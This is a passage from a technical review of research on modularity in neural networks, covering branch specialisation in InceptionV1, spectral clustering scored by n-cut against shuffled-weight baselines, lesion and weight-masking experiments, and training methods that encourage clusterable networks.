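These values agree with the limits that Voss and colleagues gave, which were less than one in $10^8$ and less than one in $10^{20}$.

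Voss and colleagues picked these examples after looking at the network, which makes the examples seem less likely than they were. But even allowing for 100 kinds of feature in each of InceptionV1's 36 branches, the chance of a coincidence as extreme as the colour result is still only about one in 100,000.

The assumption that each neuron is placed independently is a bigger problem. Curve detectors share many of their inputs, so once training has formed a few in one branch, others are likely to form there too. If the 30 neurons had instead formed three groups, each placed as a unit, the chance of finding all three in that branch would be about one in 125. The calculation therefore rules out independent placement, but it doesn't explain why the curve family ended up in the 5×5 branch.

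One possible reason the curves in mixed3b appear in the 5×5 branch is that it has the widest filters in the layer, and a wide filter can cover more of a curve. Voss and colleagues acknowledged this, but pointed out that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with similar features at the same scale. If filter width alone determined where features formed, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should also contain curves, and the one in mixed3b should also contain colour detectors, but neither does. This is a good argument that width does not fully determine what a branch specialises in, though it may still have contributed to the placement of the curves in mixed3b.

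Branches with identical designs avoid the problem. AlexNet's two branches have filters of the same size, yet one specialised in colour and the other in black-and-white. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, built a classifier that adds together the outputs of 16 small residual networks. These branches had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights. After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, some branches had become important for particular categories and others contributed almost nothing. Two branches also specialised within the same categories. One was most confident about close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and the other about pictures of their whole bodies.

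Brokman and Gilboa's explanation starts from how training changes the weights $\theta_k$ of branch $k$:

$$\nabla_{\theta_k}L=\left(\nabla_{\theta_k}v_k\right)^{\top}\frac{dL}{df}$$

Here $v_k$ is the branch's output, $f$ is the sum of all the outputs and $L$ is the error. The last factor is the same for every branch. Once the network handles a picture well, that factor is close to zero, so the other branches learn little from the picture. This explains why branches tend not to duplicate each other's work. However, these branches meet only at the end of the network, whereas those in InceptionV1 meet after every block. The result therefore shows that branches can specialise without different filter sizes, but not that filter sizes were irrelevant in InceptionV1.

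### Later layers of InceptionV1

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Matthew Bozoukov trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer from mixed4a to mixed4e. Each autoencoder kept the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero, so it needed no penalty on activity. Bozoukov then measured how much of each feature's direction lay in the neurons of a given branch.

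In mixed4b and mixed4c, the 5×5 branches contained many features for animals in a particular pose or part of the picture. In mixed4d and mixed4e, they contained more features for particular species. Colour features in mixed4d were mostly in the branch with only 1×1 filters. Bozoukov also traced a circuit from left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b, through animal faces in mixed4c, to dog fur and legs in mixed4d. At each step, the features drew most on neurons in the 5×5 branch. The network's design doesn't require this, since every branch receives the outputs of all four branches of the previous block.

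The strength of the specialisation is uncertain because Bozoukov described the shares only as parts of a feature's "total norm", which could refer to length or squared length. For animal parts in mixed4d, the 5×5 branch's share was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. In Szegedy and colleagues' design, that branch has 64 of the layer's 528 channels, or 12%. If the shares are of squared length, a random direction would average 0.12, and 0.4 to 0.6 is a strong concentration. If they are ratios of lengths, a random direction would score about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12), and most of the apparent specialisation would disappear.

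Bozoukov gave examples rather than a full list, so there is no count comparable to the 30 curve neurons. The autoencoders also trained on the ten positions in each picture with the strongest activations, which leaves out most backgrounds and probably favours animals and other prominent objects. A share of 0.5 means that half of a feature lies in other branches, so a researcher who studied only the 5×5 branch would miss that half.

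### Layers without branches

Branches might create these divisions, or they might follow divisions that networks form anyway. To find out, Voss and colleagues looked at the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They took absolute values, so that excitation and inhibition counted alike, and applied a singular value decomposition. This rewrites a table of weights as a sum of simple patterns, strongest first:

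$$|W|=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

For each pattern, $u_i$ gives every earlier neuron a score, $v_i$ gives every later neuron a score, and $s_i$ is the pattern's strength. Take an invented network in which neurons a and b feed neurons c and d. The weights a–c and b–d are 0.9, and the cross weights a–d and b–c are 0.1. With a row for each of a and b, the table splits into two patterns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.4&-0.4\\-0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

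The stronger pattern is an even background. The weaker one gives a and b opposite scores because they connect mainly to different neurons.

In InceptionV1's weights, the strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to separate high frequencies from low. Voss and colleagues also found the colour division in a copy trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. They concluded that branches probably follow a division that already exists in the weights.

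The strongest pattern is ambiguous evidence, though. Suppose that a connects to both c and d with a weight of 0.9, and b connects to both with a weight of 0.1. This table has only one pattern, and a scores much higher than b on it, even though both split their weight evenly between c and d. A difference in overall weight between colour and black-and-white neurons could therefore look like a division between them, unless one first subtracts the average. The frequency pattern does not have this problem, because every pattern after the strongest must include both positive and negative scores.

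Voss and colleagues also predicted that, if the frequency pattern reflects a real division, a layer with more than two branches should sort its features by frequency as well as colour. To test this, they trained a small ImageNet network with its first layer split into four branches. One branch specialised in high-frequency black-and-white features, another in medium-frequency, mostly black-and-white features, a third in medium-frequency colour features and the fourth in low-frequency colour features. This is only one network, but the result could easily have contradicted the prediction.

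The two-way split also recurred when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other architectures, and when they trained on photographs of scenes. They described the split as consistent but gave no numbers. They also saw specialisation in the blocks of very deep residual networks, such as ResNet-152. Each block adds its result to the same running sum, so to some extent the blocks work as parallel branches.

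These measurements each cover only one or two layers, and in all but the singular value analysis, the network's designers chose the boundaries between groups. They don't show whether an ordinary network divides into groups that run through many layers.

### A score for dividing a network

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as a graph, a set of points joined by weighted lines. In a fully connected network, each neuron is a point, and the weight of a line between two neurons in neighbouring layers is the absolute value of the network weight connecting them. In a convolutional network, each channel is a point, and the weight of a line is the sum of the absolute values in the grid of network weights connecting two channels. Filan and colleagues left out the input and the final fully connected layers of convolutional networks.

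They scored a division of the graph into $k$ groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the lines that leave group $X_i$. The volume, $\text{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of the weights attached to each neuron in the group, so a line inside the group counts twice, once for each neuron it connects. Each group adds a value between 0 and 1 to the total: 0 if none of its weight leaves the group, and 1 if all of it does. A lower total means the groups are better separated.

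In the earlier paired network, the a–c and b–d weights are 0.9 and the cross weights are 0.1. The best division puts a with c and b with d. Each neuron has a total weight of 1, so each group has a volume of 2. The two cross weights connect the groups and sum to 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2.

In the lopsided network, a–c and a–d are 0.9, and b–c and b–d are 0.1. The same groups now have volumes of 2.8 and 1.2, and a weight of 1 passes between them, so the n-cut is 1/2.8 + 1/1.2, or about 1.19. Putting b in a group of its own gives the lowest n-cut. All of b's weight leaves the group, so the score is 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/3.8, or about 1.05. Dividing by volume shows that this cut only removes a weak neuron from the lopsided network. By the weight of the cut lines alone, the two networks would look equally easy to divide, since each can be cut in two by removing lines with a total weight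 of 0.2.

### Finding the groups

Four neurons can form two groups in only seven ways, but a real network has far too many possible divisions to try them all. Filan and colleagues therefore used an approximate method called spectral clustering, usually with 12 groups:

1. Enter the weights in a table $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the line between neurons $i$ and $j$. Put each neuron's total weight on the diagonal of a second table, $D$, and compute $L=D^{-1}(D-A)$.
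2. Find the 12 eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list $v$, with one number per neuron, for which $Lv=\lambda v$, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. When $\lambda$ is small, strongly connected neurons tend to have similar numbers.
3. Describe each neuron by its 12 numbers, which place it at a point in a 12-dimensional space.
4. Sort the points with the k-means algorithm. It places 12 centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

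In the paired network, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.2 gives 1 to neurons a and c and −1 to b and d, which separates the two groups exactly. The only smaller eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every neuron the same number.

The method doesn't always find the best division, and k-means can produce different divisions from different starting points. The results were less stable for large ImageNet networks, so Filan and colleagues used 100 starting points for them instead of the usual ten.

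### Comparison with shuffled weights

A network can have a low n-cut because of its design, or because a few of its weights are much larger than the rest. To account for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled network in the same way. For convolutional networks, they shuffled which channels each line connected. A shuffled network keeps the original's layers and weights, but training no longer determines which neurons the large weights connect.

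Shuffling the four weights of the paired network can put the two weights of 0.9 in six equally likely arrangements. Two of these have an n-cut of 0.2, and the other four about 1.05. A third of the shuffles therefore do as well as the original, so its low n-cut would not be remarkable. In a layer with thousands of weights, a random arrangement is very unlikely to divide so cleanly.

Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights of each of their own networks 50 times. A trained network that was no different from its shuffled versions would have about a 2% chance of being more modular than all 50.

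### Results for small networks

The experiments used three types of network. The fully connected ones had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the small convolutional ones had three convolutional layers of 64 channels. Both types were trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The third type was a version of VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network without branches, trained on CIFAR-10.

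They also varied the training. Dropout randomly silences neurons at each step. L1 and L2 regularisation penalise large weights, by their absolute size and their square respectively. After measuring each network, Filan and colleagues trained it further while gradually removing 90% of its weights, and measured it again. The table gives the number of networks that beat all 50 of their shuffles:

| Network | Training | Before pruning | After pruning |
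|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | plain or dropout | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Fully connected | L1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fully connected | L2 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Small convolutional | plain or dropout | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Small convolutional | L1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Small convolutional | L2 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| VGG-16 | plain | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | dropout, with or without L2 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
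| VGG-16 | L1 or L2 alone | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Filan and colleagues found that fully connected networks were reliably more clusterable than versions of the same networks with shuffled weights, except when training penalised large weights. The results for convolutional networks were mixed. Pruning made VGG-16 trained with dropout more clusterable relative to its shuffled versions, but it removed the difference in small convolutional networks trained with L2 regularisation.

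Some trained networks were much harder to divide than their shuffled versions. Plain VGG-16 networks had an average n-cut of 8.2 before pruning, compared with 3.8 after shuffling. This may be because the large weights are concentrated on a few neurons, as they are on neuron a in the lopsided network. Shuffling scatters these weights, which can leave small groups that are easy to separate. A stricter comparison would also preserve each neuron's total weight, so that shuffling changed only which neurons it was strongly connected to.

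The L2 results need extra caution because a very low n-cut can come from neurons that do little, rather than from well-separated modules. Some fully connected networks trained with L2 regularization had n-cuts close to zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues reasonably considered these scores misleading and retrained the networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero.

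### Results for ImageNet networks

Filan and colleagues also tested six ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained, this time with 100 shuffles each. They included Inception-V3 but not InceptionV1, an earlier network from the same family. The last column is the n-cut divided by 12, which is roughly the share of a group's weight that leaves the group.

| Network | N-cut | Average of shuffles | Difference | Share leaving |
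|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% | 65% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% | 61% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% | 66% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% | 34% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% | 24% |

All six networks did better than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles. Five had a reported p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles. The p-value for Inception-V3 was 0.02, which implies that one shuffle did at least as well as the network.

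These results are more consistent than those for the smaller convolutional networks. Architecture can't fully explain the difference, because VGG-16 passed on ImageNet but usually failed on CIFAR-10, so the data or the details of training must also matter. The results cover only one trained copy of each ImageNet network, so they can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

### A significant difference can be small

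The shuffle comparison tests whether training has arranged the weights into groups more than chance would, not whether the groups are well separated. ResNet-34's n-cut is dozens of standard deviations below the average of its shuffles, but only because the shuffles hardly differ from one another. The difference is 0.06 on a scale that runs to 12, so the share of weight leaving a group is about half a percentage point lower than in the shuffles.

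Filan and colleagues interpreted this share exactly, as a probability. If one of the 12 groups is picked at random, and then one of the line ends attached to its neurons is picked in proportion to the line's weight, the probability that the line leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by 12. If all the weights in a network were equal and each group contained a twelfth of every layer, 11/12 of each group's weight would be on lines leading out of it, and the n-cut would be 11.

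Many of the small networks are close to that figure. Before pruning, plain fully connected networks trained on MNIST had an average n-cut of 10.02, which means about 84% of a group's weight connected it to other groups. Their shuffles averaged 10.17, or about 85%. Each of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, but someone who studied one group alone would still ignore most of its connections. With dropout and pruning, the share fell to 70%, compared with 77% for the shuffles. This difference is larger, but the groups are still far from being separate modules.

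Inception-V3's design must account for nearly all of its much more modular score of 2.9, because versions with shuffled weights score almost the same. Filan and colleagues suggested that its modular architecture was responsible. Depth probably contributes too. Suppose a network has 48 layers, with one unit of total weight between each layer and the next, and is divided into 12 groups of four whole layers. Each middle group has a volume of eight units, of which two connect it to other groups, so it contributes 0.25 to the n-cut. The two end groups contribute 1/7 each. The n-cut is about 2.8, even though no layer is divided into parts.

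The pattern in the table is consistent with this explanation. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the n-cut falls as the networks get deeper, and the average for the shuffles also falls, from 8.5 to 4.2. Low n-cuts in deep networks may largely reflect a division into early and late layers, which any deep network has and which doesn't identify parts that work side by side.

The choice of 12 groups also affects what the method can find. When Filan and colleagues repeated the test on pruned fully connected networks with 4, 7 or 10 groups, nearly all the networks still had lower n-cuts than every shuffled version. With two groups, none of the 40 did, and both trained and shuffled networks had n-cuts of about 0.33. Splitting each layer of an evenly connected network in half would give an n-cut of 1, so the algorithm had probably separated the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling within layers preserves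 that division.

### What makes a network clusterable

If groups form because parts of the network compute different things, a task with separable parts should produce more groups. Filan and colleagues tested this with pictures of two digits side by side. In one version, the two digits always matched, and the network had to identify the digit. In the other, the digits were independent, and the label was the last digit of their sum. A network could solve the second version by processing each half separately and then combining the results.

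Filan and colleagues made the same pairs from pictures of clothing, using the category numbers. All 20 fully connected networks trained on independent pairs had lower n-cuts than every shuffled version of themselves, compared with 13 of the 20 trained on matching pairs. But the networks trained on independent pairs did not consistently have lower n-cuts than those trained on matching pairs, so they were more clearly divided only relative to their shuffled versions. For convolutional networks, they put the two pictures in separate input channels instead. Only 4 of the 20 networks trained on independent pairs then had lower n-cuts than every shuffled version, though none trained on matching pairs did.

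A network trained on a mixture of digits and simple line patterns had an n-cut between those of networks trained on either alone. This counts against the related idea that different groups handle different types of picture, which predicted that the mixture would give the lowest n-cut of the three.

Filan and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on 60,000 pictures of noise with random labels. The networks could not learn the labels, and their n-cuts stayed at the level of untrained networks. After pruning, none had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference. But with only 3,000 pictures, all ten networks without dropout memorised the labels, and after pruning each had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Their average n-cut was 8.7, slightly lower than the 8.9 of similar networks trained on real digits.

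This shows that changing the weights doesn't produce groups unless the network learns something. It also weakens the link between groups and meaningful subtasks, because memorising random labels for noise has no obvious subtasks like detecting wheels or windows. A network can contain nothing a person could name and still be as clusterable as one that recognises digits.

Filan and colleagues tested whether the groups in the pruned networks depended only on which connections had survived. They shuffled the remaining weights and left the zeros in place. Networks shuffled this way were easier to divide than those shuffled in the ordinary way, but the trained networks were easier still, so both the surviving connections and their strengths contributed to the grouping.

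### Limits of the graph

The graph leaves out much of what circuits researchers use to interpret weights. It doesn't distinguish inhibitory weights from excitatory ones. In InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, for example, the inhibition between the left-facing and right-facing pathways adds to the weight between them and makes the n-cut less likely to separate them. The graph also doesn't show which neurons are active together on real images.

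Two networks that compute the same function can have different n-cuts. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by ten and dividing its output weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged but greatly changes the edge weights in the graph. Filan and colleagues corrected for this when they trained networks to have lower n-cuts, because training could otherwise have lowered the n-cut just by rescaling neurons.

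Superposition is another problem because the method puts each neuron in exactly one group. A neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both dogs and cars might belong in two. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) questions whether neurons are the right nodes for the graph and suggests using features from sparse autoencoders or matrix factorisation instead. If features divide into groups more cleanly than neurons do, the existing scores underestimate how modular these networks are.

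The method is also hard to apply to transformers. It isn't clear how to represent an attention layer as a weighted graph, because the strength of the connection between two tokens depends on the text. A transformer applies the same MLP weights to every token, so a graph of the whole computation would have to repeat those weights for each token or merge the tokens. Filan's measurements cover only image classifiers, and as he acknowledged, the weights alone don't show whether the groups perform separate functions.

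## Lesion, masking and training experiments on modularity

Researchers can test whether the groups found by clustering have separate functions by ablating a whole group at once, which they call a lesion. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) lesioned groups like those that Filan and colleagues had found.

### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues began with an ideal modular network, in which each subtask is necessary for the overall task and has its own group of neurons that does nothing else. They called a group "important" if removing it lowers the network's accuracy, and "coherent" if its neurons respond to related features of the input. Groups in the ideal network would have both properties. A program can measure both without anyone identifying the subtask.

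To measure importance, Hod and colleagues set every weight into and out of a group to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on test pictures. They measured coherence in three ways:

- **Class range.** They subtracted the smallest drop in accuracy for any class from the largest. A group that works for particular classes should have a large range.
- **Joint image.** They optimised one image to activate the whole group and recorded how strongly it did so. One image can strongly excite every neuron only if the neurons detect compatible things.
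- **Confidence.** They checked whether the network confidently assigned that image to one class.

They split each group by layer, because early and late neurons differ anyway, and compared each part with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. If a group ranks $r$th among these 20, with 1 as the most important or coherent, its percentile is $p=(r-0.5)/20$. They combined the percentiles of a network's $n$ groups into a Fisher statistic:

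$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Random groups would average 0.98. A group that ranks above all 19 random ones contributes 3.69, and one that ranks below all of them contributes 0.03. If half the groups ranked first and half ranked last, $F$ would be 1.86, although their average rank would be no better than chance. A high $F$ therefore means that an unusual number of groups stand out, even if the typical group does not.

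To describe the typical group, they averaged $2x/(x+\mu)$ over all groups, where $x$ is a group's score and $\mu$ is the mean score of its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference. For a single group, 1.2 means its score is 50% higher than the random groups' mean.

### Results by network

The table gives the Fisher statistic for groups found by clustering the weights of the whole network, with the typical-group measure in brackets. Dashes mark combinations without a result.

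| Network and dataset | Drop in accuracy | Class range | Joint image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 (1.12) | 0.91 (0.70) | 1.32 (1.00) |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 (0.84) | 0.84 (0.53) | 1.10 (1.00) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 (0.68) | 2.12 (0.41) | 1.46 (0.87) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 (1.21) | 0.49 (0.79) | 1.72 (1.04) |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 (1.06) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 (0.93) | 1.13 (0.96) | – |

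Every lesioned network had more groups of high importance than expected by chance. The typical group was more important than a random one in VGG-16 but less important in the CIFAR-10 network, so the clustering there found a few crucial groups among many that the network could do without.

The groups were mostly not specific to particular classes. On average, removing one affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. The CIFAR-10 network again had a few exceptions, which explains its high Fisher statistic for class range. There was also little sign of class-specific groups in the confidence measure. Hod and colleagues concluded that the groups tended to perform coherent subtasks that were not tied to a class. That would make sense if a group detected something like curves, which help to identify clocks, wheels and cups.

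Fully connected networks trained to add two side-by-side digits provided a clearer example of a subtask. Almost all the groups in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the picture, whereas random groups did so less. But when the grouping used weights, the pixels were part of the graph, so neurons connected to the same half were likely to be grouped together. The result shows that individual neurons favoured one half, but it gives little evidence about whether clustering can find less obvious subtasks in later layers.

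*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) described image classifiers up to ImageNet scale as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". "Highly" is stronger than the earlier measurements support, since the ImageNet networks were only slightly easier to divide than their shuffled versions.

### Groups of near-copies

A group can also be important because its neurons duplicate one another. If a layer of 64 neurons contains four copies of one edge detector, removing all four leaves the network without that detector, while removing four neurons at random almost always leaves at least one copy. The copies would look like a module even though a single neuron could perform the same function.

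Hod and colleagues tried to rule this out by also grouping neurons whose activations were correlated. Such groups should contain more copies than groups based on weights, but they were not reliably more important or coherent. The CIFAR-10 network was an exception. Its typical-group measure for the joint image was 1.33 to 1.38 with groups based on activations, compared with 0.87 to 1.01 with groups based on weights. This network was trained with dropout, which encourages redundancy among neurons.

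*Clustering units in neural networks*, a study of more than 300 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, provides evidence that dropout produces near-copies of neurons. The researchers had predicted that dropout would make networks less modular by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead, it usually raised their modularity score more than penalties on large weights did, while the number of groups hardly changed. The score rose because neurons within each group behaved more alike. The effect was smaller in wider networks. This similarity may explain why dropout also made some of Filan and colleagues' networks easier to divide, which is a reason not to treat that result as evidence of separate subtasks.

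### Grouping by inputs or by effects

The same study tested whether the groups depend on how one defines similar neurons. "Upstream" measures compare what activates two neurons, for example through the covariance of their activations over many pictures. "Downstream" measures compare what the neurons do to the output. One of these is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_o\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

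where $K$ is the number of pictures, $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations of the two neurons, and $y_o$ is the score for class $o$. The derivatives give the rate at which each neuron changes each score on picture $k$.

Suppose two neurons always fire together, but one raises only the score for "3" and the other only the score for "8". They are as similar as possible upstream, but $S_{ij}$ is zero. Two neurons that fire independently and both raise the score for "3" are similar downstream but unrelated upstream.

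The researchers used four upstream and four downstream measures, and found the best way to group each layer's neurons under each measure. The upstream measures gave largely similar groupings, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. Training made the two only slightly more similar, and the result also held in wider and deeper networks. None of the networks was convolutional, so the mismatch might be smaller in image models with more structured tasks.

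If it does carry over, neurons that detect similar things don't necessarily act together on the output. Circuits researchers mostly defined families of neurons, such as the curve detectors, by what activates them, whereas lesions measure their downstream effects. Hod and colleagues' groups could therefore be coherent according to the joint image even if lesioning them didn't affect any class more than the others.

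### Learning a mask for each subtask

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead started with a subtask and searched for the weights that performed it. They looked at weights because two functions can use the same neuron through different connections.

1. Train the network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight $w_i$ a number $l_i$, and keep the weight with probability $\sigma(l_i)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. All the probabilities start at 0.9.
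3. Train only the numbers $l_i$, on examples of the subtask, to minimise $E+\alpha\sum_i l_i$. Here $E$ is the error on the subtask, and the second term favours deleting weights that the subtask doesn't need.
4. Keep the weights whose probability is above one half. This set is the mask.

A small $\alpha$ leaves unnecessary weights in the mask, and a large one deletes necessary ones. Csordás and colleagues raised $\alpha$ until performance on the full task began to drop, then reduced it slightly.

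The mask can only keep or delete weights, not rescale them, but deletion alone can create a new function. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wortsman and colleagues, who found subnetworks that performed well on a task inside a network with fixed random weights. A subnetwork that performs a subtask may therefore be partly a product of the search for a mask. Deleting the weights the mask keeps and seeing what fails gives better evidence about the original network.

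### Specialisation without reuse

According to Csordás and colleagues, a modular network should use different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights whenever it needs the same function (reuse).

One test of specialisation used networks trained to perform both addition and multiplication on pairs of numbers, keeping the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output neurons. In a fully connected network, deleting the weights for addition reduced accuracy to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. Deleting the weights for multiplication reduced it to 20% on addition and 17% on multiplication. Guessing would give about 1%. Deleting the multiplication weights harmed addition much more than the reverse, partly because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights.

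One experiment tested whether networks reuse the same weights for the same operation. The networks learned to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output neurons for each. Deleting the weights for the first sum reduced the fully connected network's accuracy on it to 20% but left accuracy on the second at 94%. Deleting the weights for the second sum left accuracy at 92% on the first and 21% on the second. Both sums are the same operation, so a double dissociation like this one can show that two tasks use separate parts of a network without showing that the parts do different things.

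The masks for the two sums hardly overlapped. To check the method, Csordás and colleagues edited a network by hand so that both sums passed through the same hidden weights, and the masks for those layers then overlapped almost completely. They concluded that ordinary networks specialise but do not reuse functions, and that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike. They suggest that reuse requires the network to route data to a shared part without altering it, which is hard to learn with ordinary weights because they must also transform the data.

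When the researchers restored all the input and output weights and deleted only one sum's hidden weights, the network still solved both sums about 90% of the time. Other hidden weights could evidently take over, which complicates the idea that each job has a single part. Béna and Goodman warn more generally that even a double dissociation can mislead when it is based on single lesions.

### Weights for one class

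Csordás and colleagues then studied two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a simple network with four convolutional layers and the residual network ResNet-110. They trained a control mask on all ten classes, then ten more masks that each left out a different class. A mask trained without a class should exclude the weights needed only for that class. They kept the output layer's mask the same as in the control, so that mask training couldn't simply disconnect the missing class.

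Removing the weights for one class reduced accuracy on that class by 40% to 60% in the simple network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, with only small losses on other classes. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the simple network labelled many aeroplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because all three often have a blue background. Cats and dogs were so closely linked that removing the weights for one improved accuracy on the other. Dropout made the losses considerably larger, which Csordás and colleagues saw as a sign that it increases reliance on class-specific parts.

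These losses may overstate how separate the classes are. The nine-class data contain no aeroplanes, so any probability the network gives to "aeroplane" counts as an error. The search can reduce that error by deleting weights that raise the aeroplane score, whether or not those weights are also useful for the remaining classes. Fixing the output layer blocks only the simplest way to do this. A fairer test would ignore the aeroplane output while training the mask, so that suppressing it would not reduce the error.

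### Faces and objects

The ten classes of CIFAR-10 all belong to one task. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) instead examined two, face and object recognition, for which the human brain has partly separate systems. Networks trained on objects did poorly on faces, and vice versa, so the features learned for one task were not enough for the other.

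Dobs and colleagues then trained networks on both face and object recognition and used lesions to study how the networks divided the two tasks. If the systems are separate, silencing the units that matter most for each task should produce a double dissociation. They concluded that the networks had developed separate systems, although neither the design nor the training procedure required it.

According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the network's early steps were general and only the final stages were dedicated to faces. A talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide reported less separation between the two tasks when the researchers paired objects with food or cars instead of faces. Training a network on two sets of categories therefore does not always separate them as much as it separates faces and objects.

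Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the brain has a separate face system because "that is what an optimized solution looks like". The experiments support the weaker claim that ordinary training can produce such a separation. Networks trained on one task perform poorly on the other, which shows that each task needs features the other doesn't supply. To show that separating the tasks is better, researchers would also have to train networks that must share all their features and find that they do worse.

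### Training networks to be modular

Researchers have also tried to make networks more modular. Filan and colleagues changed the task by using pairs of pictures, but the results were mixed, especially in convolutional networks. They also tried two more direct interventions.

One intervention was a penalty on eigenvalues. In the small paired network used earlier to explain clustering, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 0.2 because weights of 0.1 connect the two groups, and it would fall to zero if those weights did. A network that splits completely into $k$ groups has $k$ eigenvalues of zero, so penalising the smallest eigenvalues encourages separate groups to form during training without fixing their members in advance. The other was to begin training with stronger weights inside chosen groups than between them. Both methods made simple fully connected networks more clusterable, but neither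 worked in convolutional networks.

Golechha and colleagues instead fixed the groups before training. They divided the neurons on each side of a layer into $k$ equal blocks, and measured the share of squared weight that stays within matching blocks:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{in matching blocks}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

Training then minimised $E-\lambda C$, the usual error minus a reward for clusterability summed over the chosen layers. In most experiments $\lambda$ was 40. Choosing the blocks by spectral clustering gave a slightly better start but no lasting advantage. This makes sense because the order of neurons in an untrained layer is arbitrary, so training can develop any function in any block.

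Golechha and colleagues tested the resulting CIFAR-10 network by running it with only one group switched on, to see whether that group was sufficient for recognising a class. They also ran it with only that group switched off, to see whether it was necessary. One group was both necessary and sufficient for deer, and another for trucks. A third group could recognise ships almost by itself and also helped with aeroplanes and birds. They suggested that this was because ships, aeroplanes and birds all have a pointed front, but did not test this explanation.

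These tests are more informative than a high $C$, because rescaling a neuron's weights can change both $C$ and the n-cut without changing what the network computes.

Golechha and colleagues also pruned the network separately for each class. On average, the circuits that remained in an ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters than those in the modular one. Smaller circuits would be easier to study, but part of the difference follows directly from the method. With four completely separate groups, for instance, a layer has only a quarter of its original connections, so there are far fewer useful ones to keep. The comparison does not show that a person would find the modular network's circuits easier to understand.

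A small transformer trained on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division) still solved the task when every trained component was fully clusterable, with no connections between groups. ImageNet would be a harder test because its classes share many more features, and without connections between groups the network could have to learn some of those features several times.

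### Why the results seem to conflict

The measurements of Golechha and colleagues, who described ordinary networks as "highly enmeshed", are compatible with those of Filan and colleagues, who found that many were more clusterable than chance. When Golechha and colleagues divided a CIFAR-10 network into two groups, $C$ was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random groups. Filan and colleagues' plain MNIST networks were likewise only slightly easier to divide than their shuffled versions. In both studies, the groups are far less separate than they would need to be for an inspector to study one alone.

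The baselines also differ. A clustering algorithm selects groups with strong internal weights, so it would probably find groups with $C$ above 0.5 even in random weights. The figure of 0.6 may therefore overstate the effect of training, and a comparison with shuffled weights would correct for this. Squaring the weights also makes groups look more separate. In the paired network, the groups contain 90% of the weight but 99% of the squared weight.

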